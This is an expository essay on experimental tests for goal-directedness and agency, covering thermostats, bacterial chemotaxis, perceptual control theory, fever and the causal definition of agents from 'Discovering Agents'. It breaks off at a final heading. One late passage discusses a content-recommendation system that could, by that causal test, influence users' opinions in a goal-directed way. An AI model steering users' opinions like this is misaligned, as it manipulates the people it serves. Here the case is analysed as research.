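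A false reading shows this difference. If someone holds an ice pack against the thermostat in the original heated room, the heater runs continuously and the room warms to 25 °C, five degrees above the setting. The ice barely cools the room, but it changes the signal that controls a much larger flow of energy. Nobody can give the springs a false reading, because the only way to change what they respond to is to move the block.

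Babcock and McShea's two swimmers are a harder case. A rip current carries one away from the shore, while the other swims out to escape some noisy children. The first would stop moving away if the current stopped, and the second if the noise did, but earplugs would affect only the second. Babcock and McShea treat both movements as goal-directed, along with a rock falling down a well, and say that a system is an agent to the extent that the guidance comes from inside it. By this measure, an *E. coli* bacterium, which controls the flagellum, or tail, that drives it, is more of an agent than the rock, which controls no part of itself. Their scale is compatible with the false-reading test, which distinguishes movement guided by a signal from movement guided by a force.

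Cutting the power is easier but less informative. Without electricity, the room with the thermostat cools to 5 °C, whereas the ball still rolls to the bottom of its bowl. But the room with the plain heater cools too, so this test, like Heylighen's energy condition, doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the plain heater. Some controllers also have no separate supply to cut, such as the float valve in a toilet cistern, which gets its power from the rising water it regulates.

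One test, based on Flint's idea of retargetability, is to change the reference value with a small signal. Turning the thermostat from 20 °C to 22 °C takes almost no energy, yet the heater then gives out an extra 200 watts on average for as long as the new setting lasts. Moving the anchor of the stiff spring by 2 centimetres also moves the block by nearly 2 centimetres, but the experimenter's hand supplies all the energy. The test can give false positives and false negatives. A light flap at a fork in a channel can send a heavy ball to one hollow or another, although nothing in the channel compensates for disturbances. An animal regulates the water content of its blood but may have no accessible setting for it.

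Giving the sensor a false reading seems the most useful of these tests, but it doesn't show that the system measures the outcome. For example, a heater could use an outdoor thermometer and supply 100 watts for every degree the outside air is below 20 °C. It would cancel changes in the weather exactly, and an ice pack on its thermometer would make it overheat the room. But if someone opened the window when it was 5 °C outside, the room would cool to 12.5 °C, just as it would with the plain heater. Engineers call this arrangement feedforward. To distinguish it from feedback, an experimenter has to interfere with the outcome in a way that bypasses the sensor.

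### Nagel's independent parts

Nagel hoped to exclude the ball in the bowl by requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, so that each could take any value regardless of the others. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tests several versions of this requirement. If a system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the temperature of the band both affect it. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. Requiring those forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood's water content and are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

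Nagel later required that the system itself, and not just the laws of nature, keep the disturbing and restoring variables in balance. His example was the Watt governor, whose weighted arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the engine's supply of steam. Disconnecting the governor makes any spread of the arms possible at any engine speed. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl also meets this requirement, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance between the forces on the marble.

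Bedau's reply works against the condition as Nagel worded it, but the governor and the bowl still differ. If an experimenter disconnects the governor's arms from the engine's rotation, leaves them attached to the valve and spreads them by hand, the engine will slow down in response to a false reading of its speed. The bowl has no equivalent part, and smashing it removes the restoring force.

Bedau's most elaborate pendulum has an electromagnet powered by a waterfall, and a rubber band whose temperature depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. He uses it to argue, correctly, that complexity doesn't produce a goal. But none of these additions responds to the position of the bob. If a position sensor controlled the magnet so that it pulled the bob back whenever the wind blew it aside, the pendulum would compensate for the wind.

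Bedau would probably still deny that it had a goal. He thinks goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something, and imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls exactly as it would outside the animal, but it is part of a goal-directed system because the animal benefits. If he is right, interfering with the marble and bowl alone could never reveal the goal.

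In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) call persistence and return to an attractor "too permissive" as sufficient conditions for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but what counts as success has a different origin in each. A designer chooses the thermostat's setting, whereas a cell's activity maintains the parts that carry it out. They also require an agent to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.

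*Bridging the Gap* (2025) proposes that goals emerge when systems far from equilibrium gain reliable information about their surroundings and use it in control that keeps them viable. Requiring information would exclude the plain heater, and requiring viability would also exclude the thermostat, which lasts about as long in a cold room as in a warm one. These are reasonable conditions for agency, but they are too strict for compensation, which the thermostat achieves. They also suggest a further experiment, blocking the compensation to see whether the parts responsible for it then break down.

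### Adaptation in bacteria

*E. coli* uses integral feedback to control how often it tumbles. If someone adds an attractive chemical evenly throughout the liquid, the bacteria tumble less at first but then return to their original rate. According to *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023), the rate they settle at doesn't depend on the concentration. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes measurements of the signalling inside living cells, which show the same near-perfect return after each step in the stimulus, while the stimulus is still present.

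In a simplified account of the mechanism, active receptors make the cell tumble and the attractant makes them less active. An enzyme called CheR adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors at a steady rate, which makes them more active again. A second enzyme, CheB, removes the tags, but only from active receptors. If m is the number of tags and A is the activity of the receptors, then

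rate of change of m = R − BA = B(R/B − A)

where R is the rate at which CheR adds tags and B measures how fast CheB removes them. This is the integral controller's equation, with R/B as the reference value. To take made-up numbers, if R is 3 and B is 10, the tags stop changing only when the activity is 0.3. The concentration of the attractant doesn't appear in the equation, so the activity comes back to 0.3 in any uniform concentration that the tags can offset.

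Barkai and Leibler proposed a mechanism of this kind in 1997, and in 1999 Alon and colleagues tested it by varying the amount of CheR in living cells. The cells' normal tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt both changed considerably, but the cells still returned accurately to whatever their normal rate was. Yi and colleagues then showed that this perfect adaptation results from integral feedback, according to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level*. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* reports that the central properties of the response depend on the reactions that add and remove the tags, not on the rest of the signalling pathway.

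The CheR experiment matters because a complete return does not by itself prove feedback. *Dynamic response phenotypes* also lists a kind of feedforward that can produce adaptation, in which the stimulus raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. If the two routes cancelled only because their strengths happened to match, changing the amount of one enzyme should have stopped them from matching.

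The bacteria still respond to the attractant despite this adaptation, because the controller lags behind a changing input. As a cell swims up a gradient, the concentration it meets rises steadily. This keeps its receptor activity below the reference value, by an amount that depends on how fast the concentration rises, just as the heated room stayed half a degree too warm. The cell therefore tumbles less and keeps going in the same direction. The loop holds receptor activity steady, and the drift towards the attractant comes from the error it hasn't yet removed. In the models and simulations of *Limits of feedback control in bacterial chemotaxis* (2014), though, a cell's own progress up a steep gradient feeds back into what it senses, which can shift the system into a different pattern of behaviour.

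### What a regulator must contain

In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. If the claim were true in a strong sense, an experimenter could look for the model inside a suspected controller instead of interfering with its surroundings.

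In the original setting, the regulator knows the full state of the system and chooses a response, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible (they minimise its entropy). *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that the simplest of the best regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system, a simplified copy that preserves its structure. For example, a heater might respond to cold, mild and warm weather with full power, half power and no power, so that its three responses form a simplified copy of the weather. A heater that chose at random between two equally good responses to mild weather would regulate just as well, but it would be needlessly complex, so this result wouldn't apply to it.

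A model in this sense can be just a list of responses. The theorem also does not specify the goal. A regulator that held the room at exactly 40 °C would make the outcome just as predictable as one that held it at 20 °C.

Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They start with an agent, its environment and a "good set" of acceptable combined states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the combined system never leaves once it is there. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that group. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input, and that, according to these beliefs, the agent's goal is always satisfied.

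The theorem applies to every good regulator in this sense, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its supposed belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The on-off thermostat is closer to the doorstop. In steady weather its switch can be on or off at any temperature in the band, so both positions correspond to the same belief, that the room is somewhere in the band. A marble resting in a bowl can also count as a good regulator, so the theorem can't distinguish a controller from a restoring force. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses what to treat as the agent and as its goal.

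Francis and Wonham set out a more specific result, the internal model principle, for control theory in 1976. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates it for a controller that cannot affect the environment producing the disturbances. If the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, wherever it starts, then under some further assumptions the controller must contain a model of whatever generates the disturbances. The model is again a simplified copy, but here it must change in step with the original.

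The integral controller can cancel a constant interference because its running total stays constant once the error is zero. It cannot produce steady growth without an error, so an interference that grows steadily leaves an error of a/k. A second running total, which adds up the first, can supply that growth and bring the error to zero. To cancel a regular daily cycle completely, the controller would need a part that can itself produce a daily cycle.

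The principle applies only where its conditions hold. The proportional controller reduces interference by a factor of 51 but never removes it, so the principle doesn't imply that the controller contains a model. Baltieri and colleagues also find one of the standard assumptions hard to justify. They show that a controller with such a model can be interpreted as a very limited kind of Bayesian reasoner. Bayesian reasoners revise their beliefs in light of evidence, but this controller's beliefs change in step with the disturbance and aren't affected by what it observes.

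Finding such a model inside a system wouldn't prove that the system is a controller either. When the experimenter moves the end of the damper and holds it there, the block returns only because the damper stays stretched by exactly the distance its end has moved. The damper is only a piston in oil, but this stretch serves the same function as the integral controller's running total.

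## Finding the variable that a system holds steady

An experimenter can be sure that a system is compensating without knowing which variable it is holding steady. A beaver that repairs a hole in its dam may be keeping the pond deep, stopping the flow or silencing the sound of running water. The hole changes all three and the repair restores all three, so watching the repair doesn't show which one the beaver is responding to.

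William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, devised a test for cases like this. In his theory, organisms vary their actions as much as needed to keep what they perceive near reference values. A driver, for example, keeps the car a certain distance from the centre line by turning the wheel more or less depending on the wind and the potholes. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) blamed psychologists for, among other things, failing to describe control from the behaving system's point of view.

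### The test for the controlled variable

*You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) explains the test using the example of a beaver. The experimenter first guesses, for instance, that the beaver is keeping the noise of water near zero, and then chooses an interference that should change the noise, such as a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water. If nothing compensates, the noise at the beaver's ears should rise by as much as the loudspeaker adds. If the noise stays that high, the beaver isn't controlling it. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise dies down, the result is consistent with the guess.

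A steady variable is evidence of control only if the interference was predicted to change it. The depth of the pond also stays the same when the loudspeaker plays, but that is because sound doesn't move water.

The experimenter also has to find out what quieted the noise. The loudspeaker's battery might have run out. If the beaver's pile is responsible, clearing it away will bring the noise back. The experimenter can also plug the beaver's ears, which should make it ignore the loudspeaker if it was responding to the noise. If it still buries the loudspeaker, it must be responding to something else, perhaps the sight of a strange object, and the experimenter needs a new guess about which variable it holds steady.

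The experimenter then tries other interferences until no plausible ones are left. Even then, Marken allows only a tentative conclusion. Nobody had tested beavers systematically when Marken wrote, but observations suggested that noise is one of several variables they control.

### Expected and observed variance

The comparison between prediction and result can be expressed as a number. Suppose someone has to keep a cursor on a target by moving a handle, while a computer pushes the cursor about with a disturbance that the person can't see. The cursor's distance from the target is the sum of the two effects. These made-up figures, in centimetres, cover five moments:

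| Moment | Effect of the disturbance | Effect of the handle | Cursor's distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | −3.8 | 0.2 |

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 8 for the disturbance, 8.028 for the handle and 0.028 for the cursor. If the handle had moved just as much but without any relation to the disturbance, the first two variances would have added up, so the expected variance of the cursor is 16.028. Then

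stability = expected variance / observed variance = 16.028 / 0.028

or about 572. Someone who never touched the handle would score 1, which means no control. Someone who always pushed the cursor the same way as the disturbance, and just as far, would score 0.5. Other versions of the measure take a square root or subtract the result from one, so scores are comparable only if they use the same formula.

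A passive restoring force can also produce a high score. If one of the block's two springs were 50 times as stiff as the other, the block would score 5,101, much better than the person with the handle. The experimenter therefore still has to trace what cancels the disturbance.

### Cause and effect in a tracking task

Powers ran tracking experiments of this kind with real participants. Marken reports that the correlation between cursor and handle movements was close to zero, while the correlation between the handle and the invisible disturbance was about −0.99. (In the made-up figures they are 0.06 and −0.998.) This looks paradoxical because the participants had only the cursor to guide how they moved the handle. Marken concludes that the cursor, although it was the only possible cause of the handle movements, did not cause them.

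Two variables in a feedback loop can be uncorrelated even though one drives the other, so a lack of correlation doesn't rule out a causal link. In integral control, the error sets only how fast the output changes. If the output swings back and forth regularly, it changes fastest as it passes through the middle and not at all at either extreme, so over a complete swing its size is uncorrelated with the error, even though the error drives it. In proportional control, by contrast, the output and the error are perfectly correlated. The Psychologist presents the lack of a reliable relationship between input and output as a general prediction of perceptual control theory, but whether the two are reliably related depends on the kind of controller and the amount of noise.

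Marken also gave participants the same disturbance twice. They moved the handle in nearly the same way both times, but the cursor's movements on the two trials were not highly correlated. This is probably because most of the cursor's remaining movement came from slight unsteadiness in the hand, which differed from trial to trial.

Anyone who keeps the cursor on target has to move the handle against the disturbance, whatever method they use, so the figure of −0.99 is less informative than it looks.

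A similar problem affects ordinary experiments that relate a stimulus to a response. When the air outside the heated room cools by one degree, the heater gives out an extra 100 watts on average. This 100 watts per degree is the rate at which the room loses heat, but an experimenter who treated the weather as the stimulus and the heating as the response might mistake it for a property of the thermostat. Better insulation would reduce the response without any change to the thermostat. Marken's example is a cyclist who seems to react more strongly to pedestrians on wet days, when stopping the bike takes a different squeeze of the brakes.

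Marken thinks that this illusion affects much of psychology. The variables that psychologists manipulate rarely explain more than 30 per cent of the variation in behaviour, whereas studies that take controlled variables into account typically explain over 96 per cent. But the comparison isn't fair if the latter studies consist largely of tracking tasks, in which participants have agreed to control a variable that the experimenter chose.

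The controlled variable can also be something other than a position. In another of Powers's experiments, the disturbance changed the name of a US president on a screen to that of an earlier or later one, and participants moved a handle to bring back the right name. To do this, they had to remember the order of the presidents.

### Rats and crickets guarding food

Bell (2013), in *Control in living systems*, looked for a variable that animals control without being instructed to. When one rat tries to steal food from another, the rat with the food swerves away. Earlier researchers had suggested that it uses information such as the type of food and the thief's identity to work out how far to turn. Bell and Sergio Pellis proposed that it simply keeps a certain distance between its nose and the thief's.

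They filmed seven hungry rats, each with a larger and a smaller cage-mate, and gave them either beans or banana-flavoured pellets. They analysed 36 swerves from each rat (34 from one of them), leaving out any against a wall. The angle through which the thief moved correlated at 0.45 with the angle through which the defender turned, but only at −0.06 with the distance between them. Relative to its average, the distance also varied less than the angle of the turn in every rat. The type of food affected how close the thief got before the defender moved.

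Bell and colleagues repeated the study with female field crickets. They started with 46 pairs and starved them for six days before giving one of each pair a crumb of cat food. A cricket approached from the front tends to pivot away, while one approached from behind tends to run. In both cases the distance between the heads varied less, relative to its average, than the length of either cricket's path. Across 281 encounters, the lengths of the two crickets' paths had a correlation of 0.63. The thesis gives the correlation between the thief's path and the distance between the heads as 0.18, with a p-value of 0.762. These can't both be right, since a correlation of 0.18 in so many encounters would be highly significant. The p-value fits a correlation of 0.018, so 0.18 is probably a misprint.

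The results make distance a good candidate, but they fall short of the full test. Bell didn't choose the disturbances, because the thief was a live animal that could react to the defender. Rat thieves tend to pivot with the defender, so part of the correlation between their movements may come from the thief following. A mechanical thief on a fixed course would rule this out. The comparison of variability also depends on where one measures from. A point further back on each animal would usually add a few centimetres to every distance, making the distance look steadier relative to its average without any change in behaviour.

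Bell then reanalysed films of rats that had lost one or two of the senses they might use to judge the distance. Rats with shaved whiskers kept about the same distance as intact ones. Rats that were also blind still seemed to hold a distance, though a shorter one. They may have been using hearing, smell or touch, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The evidence from the blind rats is weak for two other reasons. There were only 24 swerves, which is too few to detect a correlation between the thief's movement and the distance unless it is strong. The film labels were also unclear, so Bell identified the blind rats by comparing their distances at the start of the swerve with those in the original study. The finding that blind rats start to swerve at a shorter distance is therefore partly circular.

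A computer simulation showed that the proposed rule could produce the behaviour. The simulated defender stayed still until the thief came too close, then wandered, partly at random, until the thief was far enough away. In the 20 encounters that Bell analysed, the paths of thief and defender had a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between the thief's path and the distance was 0.29, which was not statistically significant but larger than in the real rats. Since the defender was programmed to follow the distance rule, a small sample can evidently give a correlation this far from zero even when a system is controlling the variable.

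### Variables that move together

Marken mentions a thermostat that might be controlling humidity instead of temperature. Warm air can hold more water, so heating a room from 20 °C to 22 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity from 50 per cent to about 44. A device that switched the heater on whenever the humidity rose above 50 per cent would therefore also keep the room near 20 °C, as long as the amount of water in the air stayed the same. Boiling a kettle would distinguish this device from a thermostat, though colder weather wouldn't. If the steam increased the water in the air by a tenth, the humidity device would warm the room by about 1.5 degrees, while the thermostat would leave it at 20 °C.

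The same problem arises with people catching a ball. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a ball's image rises in a particular way for someone standing where it will land. Ignoring air resistance, if the ball travels horizontally at speed u and stays in the air for a time T, then at time t its height is gt(T − t)/2 and its horizontal distance from the landing point is u(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing one by the other gives the tangent of the angle at which the person looks up:

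tan(angle) = gt / 2u

If air resistance is ignored, the tangent of a fly ball's elevation angle grows at a steady rate for a fielder standing where the ball will land. When the ball's horizontal speed is 20 metres per second, the tangent increases by about 0.245 every second. Its growth speeds up if the fielder is too far forward and slows down if the fielder is too far back. A fielder could therefore reach the ball by running so as to keep this rate constant, without predicting where the ball will land.

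Other researchers proposed that fielders keep the image moving in a straight line, or keep its velocity near a certain value. A fielder who runs to the right place may keep several of these variables fairly steady at once, so ordinary catches can't show which one the fielder is controlling. Marken noted in 2009 that nobody had done the tests needed to tell them apart, although an experiment with Frisbees, which can change course in flight, came close.

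In 2013 Shaffer, Marken and colleagues had people chase toy helicopters, which change course unpredictably. The results ruled out the hypothesis that pursuers cancel the acceleration of the helicopter's image, but did not settle which of two other variables they control. A model that controlled the image's velocity best matched where people ran, while one that kept the image moving in a series of straight lines best matched the path of the image itself.

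An interference is most useful when the rival guesses predict different responses to it. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, proposes a similar standard for models of behaviour in general. A model should reproduce what a person does under perturbations that the researchers didn't use to build it. Testing on new perturbations guards against choosing a variable afterwards just because it happened to stay steady.

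### Fever and overheating

Once the variable is known, interference can also reveal its reference value. Suppose two people have a temperature of 39.5 °C, one from a fever at its peak and the other from a long run in the heat. If someone cools them both by half a degree, the feverish person shivers, the blood vessels in their skin narrow, and they may ask for a blanket, all of which help restore the higher temperature. The runner keeps sweating and welcomes the cooling. So the feverish person's reference value is near 39.5 °C, while the runner's is still near 37 °C.

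Bell, citing earlier work, likewise describes fever as a change of reference value. The timing of the test matters because the reference value falls again when a fever breaks. The patient may still be at 39.5 °C then, but will sweat and throw off the blankets, like the runner.

Lizards are a good test because they warm themselves mainly by moving to warmer places. In 1974 Vaughn, Bernheim and Kluger put desert iguanas in an enclosure with warmer and cooler areas. After an injection of dead bacteria, the lizards chose warmer places and kept their bodies about two degrees warmer than before. Since a lizard produces little heat of its own, the injection couldn't simply have overheated them. An experimenter could also change the temperatures of the two areas to see whether the lizards adjust the time they spend in each to keep the same body temperature.

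Kluger and colleagues later infected iguanas with live bacteria and held them at fixed temperatures between 34 °C and 42 °C. More of them survived at the higher temperatures, which suggests why a lizard might have evolved to seek warmth when infected. But these lizards could not choose their temperature, so the experiment provides no evidence about their reference value.

### A steady value stored nowhere

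The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky has argued that body temperature has no single set point, and he prefers to speak of a balance point. Each response of the muscles, skin and sweat glands has a separate control loop, which becomes active at its own combination of skin and core temperatures. The loops work together because they all affect and respond to the temperature of the same body, without a central controller that compares that temperature with one stored number.

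A simple model shows how this could mislead an experimenter. Suppose one loop heats an animal whenever its temperature falls below 36.5 °C, and another cools it whenever its temperature rises above 37.5 °C. In cold surroundings the animal stays just below 36.5 °C, and in hot surroundings just above 37.5 °C. An experimenter who averaged these readings might report a set point of 37 °C, but neither loop uses that value. Warming and cooling the animal separately, and noting the temperature at which each response begins, would reveal the two thresholds. In real animals, the thresholds also depend on skin temperature, and the responses to cold begin one after another.

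This is a strong objection to inferring a stored number from a steady temperature, but the comparison between the feverish person and the runner still holds. In a fever, the thresholds for making and losing heat shift upwards, so the body still resists cooling that it wouldn't resist at its normal thresholds. The reference value then describes where these responses balance. The level to which receptor activity returns in <i>E. coli</i> is also a balance point, and no part of the cell stores it.

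### Goals that are impossible or missing

The philosopher Ehring raised unreachable goals as a problem for Nagel. As Lee and McShea explain it, Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust itself to achieve its goal, and no system can do that if the goal is impossible. Bell gives the example of a thermostat set to 50 °C. In the heated room, with 5 °C outside, the 2,000-watt heater would run constantly and the temperature would never get above 25 °C. If the air outside cooled by a degree, the room would too, so by the test for the controlled variable, nothing would be controlling the room's temperature.

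The experimenter can find this goal by making it easier to reach. If someone insulated the room so that it lost only 40 watts per degree, a plain 2,000-watt heater running constantly would warm it to 55 °C, but the thermostat would start switching the heater off at about 50 °C. The experimenter has less time with animals because, as Bell points out, a living thing, unlike the thermostat, won't pursue an unreachable state forever. Its other needs eventually take over.

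Scheffler's Holy Grail is a harder case, because nobody could reach it even with help, and it can't emit a signal. Lee and McShea mention McShea's own account, in which a larger "field" directs a goal-directed thing, as the surface of a wall directs a hand feeling for a light switch in the dark. The Grail has no field of its own, so under this account, the field would have to be something else, perhaps the legends and rumours that send people from place to place.

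A more direct reply from perceptual control theory extends the point about the thermostat's stored setting. The seeker compares each cup with a description of the Grail, which serves as the reference value. The signals come from the cups that don't match. Unlike the sound that guides a torpedo, they give the seeker little idea of where to go next, but they are enough to keep the search going.

An experimenter could test this by leaving cups for the seeker to find. Plain cups should not end the search, but one that fits the description should. A good forgery would also end it, which might suggest that the seeker only wanted a cup that looked a certain way. But if the search resumed as soon as someone exposed the forgery, the description must have included the cup's history as well as its looks. Part of Scheffler's problem remains, because if nobody could ever expose the forgery, no experiment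 of this kind could distinguish a seeker who wanted the Grail from one who would be satisfied with a perfect copy.

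## Changing what actions lead to: the causal test for agents

Most of the interferences so far changed a value, such as the outside temperature or the noise at a dam. An experimenter can also change what an action leads to. If someone rewires the heater in the heated room so that it cools, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is too cold. With 5 °C outside and 2,000 watts of cooling, the room ends up at −15 °C with the rewired heater running constantly.

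*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks as if its size was chosen for that purpose, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A test based only on what a system actually does, such as how much a goal shortens the description of its behaviour, could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

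### Values and mechanisms

The definition relies on structural causal models. Such a model has a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and random noise. To intervene on a variable, the experimenter replaces its equation, often with a fixed value. For instance, forcing the heater on replaces the thermostat's rule with "on". The temperature then no longer affects the heater, but the heater still warms the room.

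Kenton and colleagues pair each of these variables with a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the room's temperature includes the heater's power and the rate at which the room loses heat. The mechanism of the heater's state is the thermostat's rule. A blast of cold air changes the room's temperature once, but rewiring the heater changes a mechanism for as long as the new wiring lasts.

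Researchers who build causal models commonly assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in flat countries as in mountainous ones. Agents violate this assumption because a lasting change in an action's consequences changes their rule for choosing it. The experimenter therefore looks for mechanisms that change when other mechanisms are changed.

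### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left.

Kenton and colleagues set p to 0.75 and q to 0.9. A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese by going right when it is there, or by slipping left when it is there instead. The probability of finding it is

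0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right. Changing either p or q reverses the better choice, and changing both restores it:

| p (no slip) | q (cheese on the right) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
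| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the advantage from 0.40 to 0.10, but right is still the better choice. An experimenter who tried only that change might wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt. If p is 0.5, the choice makes no difference wherever the cheese is, so changing q can't show whether the mouse adapts.

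A mouse that plays many rounds, and can learn only from earlier ones, responds differently to a one-round change than to a lasting one. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left for a single round, a mouse that has learned to go right still goes right. If the cheese is mostly on the left from then on, the mouse learns to go left, and the experimenter has to wait until its choices settle before recording them.

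### Recovering decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure for systems whose decisions and goals nobody knows in advance. The experimenter takes two variables at a time, including mechanisms, and holds all the others fixed. If changing the first variable changes the second under at least one setting of the others, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. In the mouse example, arrows run from the mechanisms of the ice and the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

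These arrows show that the mouse adapts, but not whether it wants the cheese or just likes one of the squares. To find out, the experimenter can hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and let the mouse learn this. If it then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The experimenter also has to check that the mouse adapts because of the consequences of its choice. One way is to carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Once the mouse has learned this, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. If moving the cheese still affects the choice, the consequences can't be the reason.

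An arrow that passes both checks is "terminal" in the paper's terms. It runs from the mechanism of something the agent values for its own sake to the mechanism of a decision. A second algorithm uses these arrows to label the decisions and goals, and assigns each linked group to a separate agent. A third works in the opposite direction, starting from a proposed diagram of decisions and goals and deriving which mechanisms should respond to which.

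The procedure can distinguish an effect that a system aims at from a side effect. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a content-recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers commonly build such models from data on past users. A change in how people react to recommended content would then change the predictions, and therefore the system's policy. By the causal test, the system would be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

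The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. With 20 two-valued variables, showing that one doesn't affect another requires trying all 262,144 combinations of the other 18. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that these experiments recover the correct diagram of agents, decisions and goals if five assumptions hold:

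- Each agent has its own goals, separate from those of other agents, and its decisions can affect them.
- Every agent chooses the best available policy after any change of mechanism, given what the other agents do.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows point to.
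- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Two further theorems cover translating between the diagrams. Under the same assumptions, turning a diagram of decisions and goals into one of mechanisms and back again reproduces the original. Starting from a diagram of mechanisms, the round trip reproduces the original only if that diagram came from a system that meets the assumptions and every mechanism that responds to another also has a terminal arrow pointing to it.

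The assumption about terminal arrows rules out in advance that anything except a decision could adapt in this way. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments can pick out the agents if only agents adapt like this, but not that whatever passes the test is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

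They also describe two cases in which the procedure fails. If a robot and a human share a goal, the procedure treats all their decisions as those of one agent. If two agents can each directly affect only the other's goal, and one acts after seeing what the other did, it misses one of them.

### The thermostat and its designer

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the rewired heater that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it keeps its old rule. But designers who knew that the device cooled would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The system that includes the training process is an agent, because training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the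 trained policy is generally not an agent once it is frozen.

A thermostat can still compensate for some changes of mechanism. If someone replaces the 2,000-watt heater with a 1,600-watt one, the thermostat runs it 94 per cent of the time instead of 75, and the room stays in its temperature band. The thermostat's rule hasn't changed, but an experimenter who recorded only the daily running time might think it had. Disconnecting the heater from the room would correct this mistake. If the experimenter then warmed and cooled the room by other means, the thermostat would keep switching the heater on and off, with no effect on the room. A person who used the switch to keep warm and knew the heater was disconnected would have no reason to touch it.

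The mouse, by contrast, adapts its policy from one round to the next but can't compensate for a slip, because the example gives it no second attempt. A system can therefore have either ability without the other. A system that gets a negative result in the causal test may still seek something in the sense used earlier, where the thermostat qualified.

If the test includes the process that created an object, almost any useful object counts as part of an agent. If a plumber had picked the rock to fit the pipe, a wider pipe would have led to a bigger rock. The plumber does all the adapting, so it seems more informative to name the plumber than to call the plumber and the rock an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, deal with this partly by distinguishing timescales. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat within minutes, whereas a species needs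 many generations to evolve thicker fur. Experimenters should therefore report how long they waited and what did the adapting.

The verdict on frozen policies also depends on what counts as the policy. Suppose that training included both ordinary ice and ice that usually sends the mouse the wrong way, and that the frozen policy can take recent slips into account. It could then change direction within a few rounds without retraining. Its rule for a single round would have changed, even though it followed the same rule for responding to its whole history throughout. The same could be true of a real mouse, whose way of learning may never change.

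*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. In its example of execution, a control program compares the actual state of some software with the desired state and applies a known series of corrections. A developer wrote that policy in advance, much as a designer fixed the thermostat's rule. Systems at the other extreme work out new courses of action while they run. The paper treats the difference as a continuum, which fits the frozen policy better than a yes-or-no verdict does.

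### Whether the system knows about the change

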